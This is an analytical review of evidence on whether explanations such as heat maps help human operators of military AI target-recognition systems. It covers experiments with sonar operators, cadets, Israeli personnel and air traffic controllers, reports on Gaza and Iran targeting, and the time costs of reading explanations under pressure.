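| Four, none on a vehicle | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Four, including launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| Four, including all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

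They conclude that people did worse with entirely false cues than with no cues at all. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't fair. The top row covers all 180 images, while each other row covers a different 60. On open ground, participants did best when every box was wrong and worst when all three vehicles had boxes. The boxes are unlikely to have caused that, so some sets of images were probably easier than others. A fairer test would compare each set of 60 with the same 60 images without boxes.

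Other early trials suggest that how much a program helps depends on how many false alarms it produces. See and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Jauer and colleagues in which people designated the right target in radar images 67% of the time without help. A program that produced three false alarms per image left this unchanged, but one that produced a single false alarm per image raised it to 90%. In the 1997 experiment, at least one of the four boxes in every image marked something other than a vehicle, and in a third of the images all four did.

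Some early recognisers also offered a simple explanation based on examples. In a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, also described by See and colleagues, people looked for targets among black silhouettes on a distorted background. A simulated recogniser marked possible targets and could show the closest matching target, that match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. It always found 90% of the targets, with a false-alarm rate of either 10% or 40%.

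People did better with the recogniser than without it in every condition. Showing three matches gave the best results when the false-alarm rate was low and the worst when it was high. Perhaps a wrongly marked object was more persuasive when it came with three possible identities. A display that did well in trials with an accurate recogniser could therefore be the worst choice with a less accurate one. For urgent decisions, most participants said they would prefer a single match with a confidence rating.

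### Crews and analysts

*A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) reports a trial of a recogniser aboard JSTARS, a US aircraft that uses radar to watch vehicles on the ground. During demonstration flights, the recogniser put boxes around suspected launchers and labelled them, for example "TEL UP" for a launcher with its missile raised. Four crew members completed questionnaires afterwards, and an engineer observed them on one 11-hour flight.

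All four found the labels useful. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no effect, they rated the boxes' effect on their awareness of the situation at 4.75. Three wanted the display to include the recogniser's confidence in each label. The software already offered a probability in a separate window, but the three people who rated the window's effect on workload gave it an average of 2.3, meaning it added slightly to their work. A number beside the label might have given them the same information with less effort.

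The trial collected opinions and observations, and didn't measure whether the crew found more launchers or made fewer mistakes. This matters because participants in the 1997 experiment became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Riegler and colleagues also interviewed two image analysts to work out the steps in their job. But no known experiment has tested how explanations of a recogniser's detections affect the accuracy of working imagery or intelligence analysts. Results from sonar operators or aircrews may not apply to analysts. If an analyst can compare an image with last week's, that comparison may be a better way to check a label than a heat map, or it may help the analyst use the heat map.

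### Why people like explanations that don't help them

The mine hunters who saw a use for heat maps may have been right, even if the maps didn't make their classifications more accurate. A heat map can reassure an operator that the recogniser responded to the object and not to a patch of seabed, or help the operator justify a decision to an officer. People asked whether an explanation is "useful" may have any of these uses in mind.

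People may also prefer a display for reasons that have little to do with performance. See and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Fulkerson in which software marked targets in radar images along with one, four or eight false alarms. The marks significantly improved participants' performance only when there was one false alarm. But participants were most comfortable with a middling number and found too few disconcerting.

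People can also be slow to notice how well a system works. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an earlier version of its experiment in which an object detector improved, stayed the same or got worse over three rounds. These differences had no significant effects, so the researchers kept the detector at 80% accuracy in the new version.

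People's preferences can still give some indication of which detector is more accurate. Petsiuk and colleagues asked 32 online workers to compare heat maps from two detectors, one much more accurate than the other. The workers preferred the better detector's map in 50.2% of their responses and the other's in 27.4%. But both detectors had correctly identified every object in the test, so the result can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

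### Poor maps, poor training or the wrong idea

Better heat maps can help people answer some questions. *ODAM* (2023) describes a test in which people saw a heat map and drew a box around the object they thought the detector had found. They were right 94% of the time with ODAM's maps and between 14% and 61% of the time with three older methods. An operator looking at a convoy could use such a map to see which truck a detection referred to, although the yellow box on an ordinary display would also show this.

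Map quality seems to matter much less when people have to classify the object. Müller found that even badly distorted maps usually did little harm. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces just as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. In another, clear, well-placed maps made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Even a perfect map of a possible mine would only highlight the object and its shadow, which the operator is already looking at.

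Explanations are more promising for training, but the evidence is indirect. Müller describes two studies that used heat maps as feedback while teaching people to tell similar categories apart, such as species of butterfly or bird. The learners were more accurate in a later test. A navy could train operators the same way, using sonar images whose correct labels the instructor knows. During operations, by contrast, the heat map would accompany a new label that might be wrong.

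Knowing how AI works is probably not enough to benefit from an explanation. In one experiment in Müller's review, AI experts gained no more from heat maps than other people did on a simple classification task. Knowing the subject is more important. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) compared how people judged a classifier's labels for familiar handwritten digits and for digits in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. People struggled to spot the errors in the Kannada digits, although they spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts. An operator who can't read a sonar image may have the same difficulty.

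Müller's explanation is that heat maps show people where to look, while most classification tasks require them to know what they are looking at. This fits much of the evidence. In earlier research on visual inspection, people consistently did better when a display highlighted the right place, and the Siemens factory workers described above used heat maps to find small defects. Deciding whether an object is a mine or a rock is a different task, because the operator has usually already found the object.

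On this view, a heat map might help more when an operator is searching a wide strip of seabed. But a detector can mark a suspicious object with a plain box, which is quicker to produce and easier to read.

Designers could also combine heat maps with information about what the model recognised, such as similar examples. Müller reports that such combinations generally worked better than heat maps alone. However, researchers had often designed these studies to show the advantages of a new method, and most of the studies asked people to judge the AI rather than classify images. A simple first step for mine hunting would be to test operators with heat maps that an expert had drawn by hand. If operators did no better with those, improving the heat-map software would be unlikely to help them.

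## Do explanations change decisions to strike?

The mine hunters in the previous section only had to identify objects. An officer who approves a strike also has to decide whether destroying the target justifies the likely harm to people nearby. Three recent experiments with military participants tested decisions closer to this one, but only one included explanations.

### A replica of a targeting system

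In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky describe two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a close copy of an AI system that recommends targets and asked participants whether they would approve strikes in a set of scenarios. Some participants received target information from the system and others from human intelligence officers. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, so no real strike depended on the answers.

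Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians). He writes that more detailed information eliminated this gap, while the paper's abstract says only that explanations reduced it. His summary doesn't give the size of the gap, and he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

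According to a reader's notes on the paper, posted under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the scenarios in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. The "explainable AI" in this study was therefore not a heat map. Source data is evidence about the target, but it doesn't show how the system weighed that evidence. A human analyst could supply the same data to support a recommendation.

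That may be why it had an effect. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let people check the answer, and an officer can compare a photograph or an intercepted call with other intelligence. But three items can also mislead. If a system holds three items suggesting that a man is a militant and seven suggesting that he is a civilian, a screen that shows only the three will look convincing. Another reader of Schneier's post asks how an analyst could know whether the system had withheld something.

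The reader's notes also suggest that the first experiment had no source data and the second always did. If so, the estimated effect of the explanation comes from comparing two experiments, and other differences between them may have contributed to it.

### Were the extra approvals right?

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky interpret the gap as algorithm aversion, but that term applies only if the machine's advice is at least as good as the human officers'. If the officers have more reliable information, people should approve their recommendations more often.

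Even the larger gap at high collateral damage could come from a consistent rule. Suppose an officer gives the destruction of a genuine target a value of 10, and approves a strike if the expected value exceeds the expected harm to civilians. (The law has no such units, but it forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.) The officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the machine 70%, so the expected values are 9 and 7. If the expected harm is 2, the officer approves both strikes. If it is 8, the officer approves only the one that the human analyst recommended. Doubt about a target matters more when more civilians are at risk, because they may die whether or not the target is genuine.

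An explanation that removes this hesitation is an improvement only if the recommendations deserve more approval. Suppose the machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and an explanation raises the number of approvals from 60 to 70. Both of these outcomes would fit:

| | Without source data | With source data, outcome A | With source data, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 50 | 62 | 56 |
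| Wrong recommendations approved | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The approval rate is the same whether the source data helps officers tell good recommendations from bad ones or leads to four more wrongful strikes, so we can't use it to tell which happened. The gap between human and machine advice could also close because people became more sceptical of the human officers.

Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but a lower approval rate for machine advice than for human advice doesn't rule it out. If the evidence supported only 60% of each kind of recommendation, and participants approved 90% of the human ones and 80% of the machine's, they would have trusted both too much. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations, but someone can think carefully about three misleading items and still approve the wrong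 strike.

Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. These characteristics have no bearing on whether a particular target is genuine, and an explanation may not counteract their influence.

### Shoot or hold fire

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy on decisions that had right and wrong answers. Each cadet acted as the gunner of a remotely operated weapon protecting a patrol, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past a member of the patrol. The cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent first.

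Cadets watched two series of clips. In one, a stranger held a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like a real recogniser's, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes over the labels. The researchers had told them that labels could be wrong, which may have encouraged them to ignore the labels altogether. But the cadets often misjudged what they saw. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that on the clearer footage of the first series, cadets were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the strangers with cameras. A correct "camera"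 label could have prevented many of those mistakes if the cadets had believed it.

The experiment also can't rule out a useful effect. On the clearer footage of the second series, the estimate for correct labels is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, so correct labels could have multiplied the odds of a right decision by anything from about 0.7 to 3.3, compared with the average of the three label conditions. The analysis also estimated a single effect for rifle and camera clips together, which could hide a benefit limited to the camera clips.

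### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied how people respond to advice that arrives after they have made a decision. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In some trials they received no advice. In the others, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer.

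The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were no older than 25 and had attended university. These are the main results for AI advice in the easier trials, where participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
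| Trials in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets were no better at accepting its right answers, and conclude that accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones may need different remedies.

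However, the figures for rejecting correct advice are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they limited this analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But it covers 516 of the cadets' trials, nearly as many as the roughly 524 easier trials that would have included any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9). The 44.4% therefore seems to include cadets who already had the correct answer and had no reason to switch. Only about half of the advice was correct, so neither group could have scored much above 50%, and their similar scores are weak evidence for or against algorithm aversion.

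The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but military training may not have caused it. The public correctly identified 52% of the practice aircraft, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, although five practice trials measure skill only roughly. The cadets also answered three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and more of them were men.

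Cadets treated human and AI advice much alike, but they switched almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still under way. The public hardly responded to this information. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. In this experiment, though, the information about testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it didn't help. A supplier's assurance could influence officers in the same way, whether or not the tests resembled the conditions they face.

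Unlike the West Point cadets, the Israeli participants were warier of the machine than of people. This may be because no civilians were at risk in the aircraft task, but that is only a guess, since the studies also differed in the participants' nationality and experience and in the kind of advice they received.

### Approval times in Gaza

Reports from Gaza describe people approving machine-generated targets with little hesitation. Most concern Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they share with known militants. Lavender isn't a target recognition system, but it raises the same question about human review.

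Fortune (2024) summarises an investigation in which unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people. They said they knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If one name in ten was wrong, the list would have included 3,700 people who weren't militants, and checking their sex would have missed nearly all the men among them. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

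The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that +972 Magazine, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet behind the investigation, exaggerated the role and impact of such tools, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, published in September 2026, reports that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions and that limits on civilian deaths were never meant to produce automatic approvals.

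Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites a related allegation that a military intelligence unit loosened the system's search criteria in the first weeks of the war. If commanders lower the threshold, reviewers receive more wrong names, however carefully they work.

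The right explanation might expose such a problem. Opinio Juris describes a hypothetical, crude model that looks for men of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative organisation. A reviewer who saw only a score of 85 might accept it, but if an explanation showed that the score rested on those three facts, the reviewer could see that they didn't make the man a lawful target. The reviewer would also need the authority to act on that conclusion.

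The accounts also differ on what human analysts do. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, media reports claim that analysts merely confirm targets from another system, Gospel, while the military says its goal is a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and an analyst's. A match is much less reassuring if the analyst has already seen the system's recommendation than if they worked independently.

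Human review before approval also limits how far the Israeli experiment's results apply in practice. The NZ Herald describes a process in which an intelligence analyst vets the machine's recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. The officer may therefore treat a recommendation as the analyst's advice, in which case the extra caution that participants showed towards the machine might disappear even if the machine doesn't explain its recommendation.

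### How war differs from a survey

The experiments don't refute the reports of hasty approval, because researchers asked participants for their own judgement, whereas people in war also act under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with individual bias.

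Pressure can also come from superiors who want more targets struck, which nobody in the experiments faced. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) repeats a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the military chief said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. After 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. Ben Daniel is a fierce critic of the war, and his article doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a particular strike.

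When operators must work faster, they have less time to read what is on the screen, including any explanation. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli military sources acknowledged making more mistakes about nearby civilians in June 2024, when a hostage rescue went wrong and they had only minutes to respond.

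Officers may also check a recommendation less carefully after approving hundreds of sound ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Short experiments can't reproduce that habit. Kahn and colleagues' own participants saw 10 aircraft, and the Australian cadets saw 12 clips.

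Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to accept a machine's identification of a target. A survey participant who rejects a genuine target loses nothing, while an officer may fear that the target will later kill someone. Fear can also make people reject a correct identification. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. One of Schneier's readers wonders whether the Israeli participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

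Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more serious danger than bias in individual decisions, though he bases this on theory, not on the experiments. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the human recommendations and only 70% of the AI system's, they would approve 90 strikes a year from the human process and 12,775 from the AI system. An explanation that led officers to approve 90% of the AI system's recommendations would add another 3,650.

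## What do explanations cost in time and attention?

An explanation can delay a decision at three points. The computer has to produce it, the operator has to read it, and if it conflicts with the operator's own view, someone has to work out which is right. The average delay per detection is:

extra time = wait for computing + reading time + (share of conflicts × time to resolve one)

Suppose a heat map takes 2 seconds to appear and 5 seconds to read. In 10% of cases it conflicts with the operator's view, and each conflict takes 30 seconds to resolve. The average delay is 2 + 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 10 seconds per case.

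Some heat maps need thousands of runs of the model, but software can often do this work before the operator opens the detection. Operators need a simpler display or more practice to read explanations faster. The time they spend on conflicts is worth keeping, because an explanation that never makes an operator reconsider can't correct a mistake. The French mine hunters described earlier took longer with heat maps, but their total response times don't show which of these delays was responsible.

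### A queue that keeps growing

Suppose a detection reaches an operator every 30 seconds and takes 25 seconds to handle, so the operator keeps up. If explanations raise the handling time to 35 seconds, two detections still arrive every minute, but the operator finishes only 60 / 35 = 1.71, and the backlog grows by one about every three and a half minutes. After an hour, 17 detections are waiting, and a new one will wait ten minutes. A vehicle may have driven away by then. Computing the heat maps in advance would cut the handling time to 33 seconds, which is still longer than the 30 seconds between detections.

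Even a shorter explanation can cause long waits, because real detections arrive in bursts. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to handle, a standard formula gives the average wait:

wait = s² / [2 × (a − s)]

If detections arrive 30 seconds apart on average and the operator takes 25 seconds to handle each one, the average wait is about 63 seconds. Adding an explanation that takes 3 seconds raises the average wait to 196 seconds, although the operator can still keep up on average.

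An operator who needs 35 seconds per detection but has only 30 must save 5 seconds per detection. The operator could ignore half of the explanations or spend less time looking at the image. Spending less time on the image is worse, because the explanation would then replace part of the inspection it was meant to support. The operator might also stop checking a second sensor, approve high-scoring detections with barely a look, or never open the low-scoring ones. No known experiment has measured which of these shortcuts users of a target recogniser take.

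### How much time operators have

Reporting on the 2026 war in Iran gives some idea of the pace. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the opening days hit more targets per day than any US or Israeli campaign in recent decades. According to Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after day 10. GZERO Media (2026) cites the reporter Katrina Manson, who says that language models raised the number of targets the Maven system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes a US Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets that people dismiss as well as those they choose. These figures convert to the following average intervals:

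| Pace | One every |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 300 to 500 targets struck a day | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 5,000 targets processed a day | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds |

Many people work at once, so none of these intervals is the time one person spends on one target. If a cell of 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, it would have 72 seconds of working time per decision. If three people had to review every target, each reviewer would have 24 seconds, and a 10-second explanation would take up much of that.

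Strike counts can also make target review look more rushed than it was. Park writes that the rate of adding targets probably fell as the original list ran out, since new targets take time to identify and validate. People may therefore have checked many of the first day's targets long before the war. But strike counts leave out the detections that people reviewed and rejected.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, calls the time operators have to review targets "exceedingly small" in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and no known public record shows how long reviewers spent on each target.

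Software can speed up targeting without reducing the time analysts spend checking each target. Commanders decide how much of the saved time goes into checking. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target took 100 minutes, 3 of them for analysis, and software cuts the collecting to 7 minutes. In the same 100 minutes, the analyst could finish ten targets with 3 minutes of analysis each, or five with 13 minutes each.

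### What a clock does to explained advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how people use explained advice when they have to hurry. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it, which participants could check against the rules. Its recommendation was the best answer 60% of the time, the second-best (worth half a mark) 20% of the time, and wrong 20% of the time.

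In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a clock or with timers that recommended 60 seconds per alien. Some saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Over-reliance in the table is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that participants also gave:

| | Score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
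|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No clock, advice immediately | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No clock, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Clock, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Clock, advice immediately | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Clock, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The timing of the AI's advice made no significant difference without time pressure. When time was limited, people who saw the advice immediately were 14 seconds faster than those who gave their own answer first, but they copied significantly more of the AI's poor answers. The two groups still scored about the same. The AI gave a poor answer to only 40% of the questions, so the extra copying affected about 6 questions in 100, and some of the copied answers earned half a mark.

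At these speeds, a person would treat about 88 aliens an hour with immediate advice and 65 when answering before seeing the advice. With immediate advice, they would earn about 65 marks an hour instead of 50, but lose about 23 instead of 16. A clinic with a long waiting list might accept that trade-off, but in targeting, some of the lost marks would be strikes on the wrong people.

The smaller experiment had 159 participants, who alternated between five-minute periods with and without a clock. After working with the clock, they stayed fast without it. If operators behave the same way, habits they form when busy could persist when they have more time.

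All the advice in both experiments came with an explanation, so the results can't show how much time the explanations themselves took. The explanations were also easy to check, unlike a heat map of a radar image.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Swaroop and colleagues attribute over-reliance partly to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust from there. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner. An operator who sees the label "tank" first may look for a turret and stop at anything that resembles one. If operators have to name the vehicle before seeing the label, they start from the image and know there is a discrepancy to resolve when the recogniser's label differs from theirs.

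This safeguard is likely to be the first one dropped under a deadline, because it takes time on every detection and helps with only a few. A supervisor would also notice the slower pace the same day, but might never learn about the mistakes the safeguard prevented. If the experiment's results with a clock also held for a recogniser that is right 90% of the time, answering first would add 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes, over 100 detections. The operator would accept 4.4 wrong labels instead of 5.9, which works out to about 16 extra minutes for each mistake avoided.

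An operator required to answer first can still avoid thinking by entering a quick guess and then copying the recogniser. Swaroop and colleagues also cite evidence that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may mainly help people who over-rely on it. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how much they over-relied on the AI. On hard, timed questions, answering first raised the scores of the half that over-relied more from 55% to 70%. The other half scored about the same either way and worked faster with immediate advice. The analysis was exploratory and the subgroup had perhaps two dozen over-reliers, so it needs repeating. But people's over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted their over-reliance in the next ten, which suggests that a unit could use training exercises to find the operators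 who most need to answer first.

### Raising the stakes

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested whether people read explanations more carefully when a mistake has consequences for them. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 24 reviews, answering first and then seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong half the time. About a third saw no explanation, a third saw the most influential words highlighted, and a third saw written reasons from ChatGPT.

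Each participant completed eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 cents for a correct answer. Another also deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer, and the third paid the 50 cents only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds.

The written reasons led to significantly higher accuracy than highlighted words or no explanation. This is surprising, because ChatGPT wrote a reason for whichever label it was given, right or wrong. Perhaps its arguments for wrong labels were less convincing. The deadline reduced the benefit. People with written reasons became significantly worse at using right advice to correct their mistakes and at keeping their right answers when the advice was wrong. Under the deadline, people took about 20 seconds per review, although they were allowed 30 and took about 30 under the other rules.

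The threat of losing money didn't make people slower or reliably more careful. When the advice came with written reasons, they became somewhat worse at using correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. But losing 80 cents is very different from being responsible for a death. People are also barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews without help, so these participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

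### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers are a closer parallel to military operators because they are trained professionals who work under time pressure and whose mistakes can kill. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues tested 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training (*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, 2025). In a simulator in Toulouse, an algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

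One display showed only the proposed routes and the orders to give. The other added a "heat map" of the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. This map showed what would happen if the controller chose differently, whereas the heat maps described earlier showed which inputs had influenced the algorithm. That makes it closer to a counterfactual, and it may be more useful to someone who has to give the order.

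With the heat map, a brain-activity index of mental workload was lower (p = 0.034) and people were more willing to use the system (p = 0.048). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the heat map had no real effect. The difference in a brain-activity measure of acceptance was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.070), nor was the difference in how much people thought the system would improve their work.

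These are weak results from 21 people and several measures, and the experiment didn't measure whether controllers decided faster or more accurately. The workload index may have been lower because the heat map made the problem easier to understand, or because people thought less about whether the proposal was right.

The interviews were less favourable. Experts generally preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would waste time, clutter the screen and hide critical information. Students liked it more. Many considered it better suited to training and planning than to live control.

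A small Danish trial of alerts from search drones also found that people commented positively on explanations that didn't measurably help them. Eight people, most of them from the emergency services, saw 6 or 14 alerts a minute from five simulated drones. Adding the type of object, its colours and the AI's confidence had no significant effect on their speed, accuracy or sense of workload. With so few people, the trial could have missed a useful benefit or a serious delay.

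### Fewer or shorter explanations

Both groups of controllers thought that help would be most useful on request, when the work was heavy or complex. If explanations appeared only on request, an operator who agrees with the label could move on without reading one. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work that found controllers value explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI or have to document a decision. When they agree with it, an explanation may only add to their workload.

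The weakness of giving explanations on request is that an operator has to suspect a problem before asking, and one who has accepted a wrong label has no reason to ask. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, argues that analysts must know when to question the machine. Swaroop and colleagues didn't test explanations on request and leave open whether these would work under time pressure.

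Software could instead select doubtful detections for explanation, such as those with low confidence scores. In the queue example, explaining one detection in five would raise the average handling time from 25 seconds to 27. But doubtful detections will probably cause more conflicts. If half of them caused a conflict that took 30 seconds to resolve, each explanation would take 2 + 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 22 seconds, and the average handling time would be 29.4 seconds. The operator would still keep up on average, but if detections arrived at random, the average wait would be at least 12 minutes. This approach would also miss the errors that a recogniser makes with high confidence.

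Showing help only occasionally can also make people over-rely on it. Some of Swaroop and colleagues' participants received immediate advice on some questions, delayed advice on others and none on the rest. Without time pressure, they over-relied on the immediate advice more than people who received it every time. Under time pressure, over-reliance was already high, and occasional advice didn't raise it further. An operator who sees explanations only on difficult cases might likewise give them too much weight.

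A layered display would start with a brief warning and let the operator open more detail. The warning should state the fact most likely to change the decision, which may be unrelated to how the recogniser works. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians. O'Connor writes that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon hasn't released its findings. If the intelligence was out of date, a note of its age beside the target might have helped more than a heat map, and would have taken about a second to read.

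The right amount of detail also depends on the job. Cartocci and colleagues suggest very short cues for tower controllers, who have to act immediately, and more detailed displays for controllers who manage aircraft between airports and have more time. A gunner likewise usually has less time than an imagery analyst.

A force could also keep its explanations and add people. Two operators sharing the queue would have 60 seconds for each detection, well above a handling time of 35 seconds. But much of Maven's appeal is that it needs so few people, and extra reviewers would reduce that advantage.

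## Are explanations more useful in testing, at the console or in a later inquiry?

An operator has to read an explanation while the next detection is waiting. Testers and investigators have more time and can check an explanation by altering the image and rerunning the recogniser.

| | Testing | Console | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days or weeks | Seconds or minutes | Weeks or months |
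| Reader | Engineers and testers | Operator | Investigators, lawyers and commanders |
| Question | Where will the recogniser fail? | Should I accept this label? | Why did this happen, and who could have prevented it? |
| Cost of a wrong explanation | A wasted test, or a fault that goes into service | A wrongful strike or a lost target | The wrong cause or person gets the blame |
| Can the reader check it? | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the records survive |

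A misleading heat map can do a lot of harm in testing. If it makes a recogniser that relies on mud appear to rely on turrets, the fault goes into every copy the armed forces install. But testers have a chance to discover the mistake before installation.

### Heat maps in the Pentagon's test tools

JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, is a Pentagon programme that develops software for testing AI models. Kitware, one of the contractors, says on its page *CDAO JATIC* that defence programmes had been writing their own test tools, with little guarantee that the tools would work together. Kitware contributes two toolkits. XAITK, which includes the xaitk-saliency heat-map software described earlier, came from DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) degrades images in ways that imitate real conditions, so testers can see how quickly a recogniser's performance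 declines.

A guide in the NRTK documentation combines the two. It applies five levels of blur and five levels of "salt" noise, which turns random pixels white, to 27 drone images. The lowest level of each leaves the image unchanged. At every level, the software measures the accuracy of a detector trained on drone images and makes D-RISE heat maps for up to ten detections per image.

To compare the maps, the software keeps only the highest-scoring part of each one and measures how well it matches the true box around the object. Suppose this part covers 400 pixels, the box covers 600, and they share 300. Then 75% of the highlighted area is inside the box, half of the box is highlighted, and the overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) is 300 / 700 = 0.43. If noise cuts the shared area to 100 pixels, the overlap falls to 100 / 900 = 0.11, which may mean the detector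 is now responding to something else. The software also checks whether the detector is more confident when the match is better.

Accuracy fell sharply as blur and noise increased. According to the guide, blur hardly affected the detection of one large object, but a little salt noise lowered the confidence and moved the map towards nearby pedestrians.

The guide's printed output doesn't support this conclusion well. The software could compare maps only where the detector found the same object again, so it skipped three of the five blur levels, leaving the original image and one blurred copy. For salt noise, it skipped three of the four levels it tried, leaving only the original, although the commentary describes four maps. The commentary may come from an earlier run.

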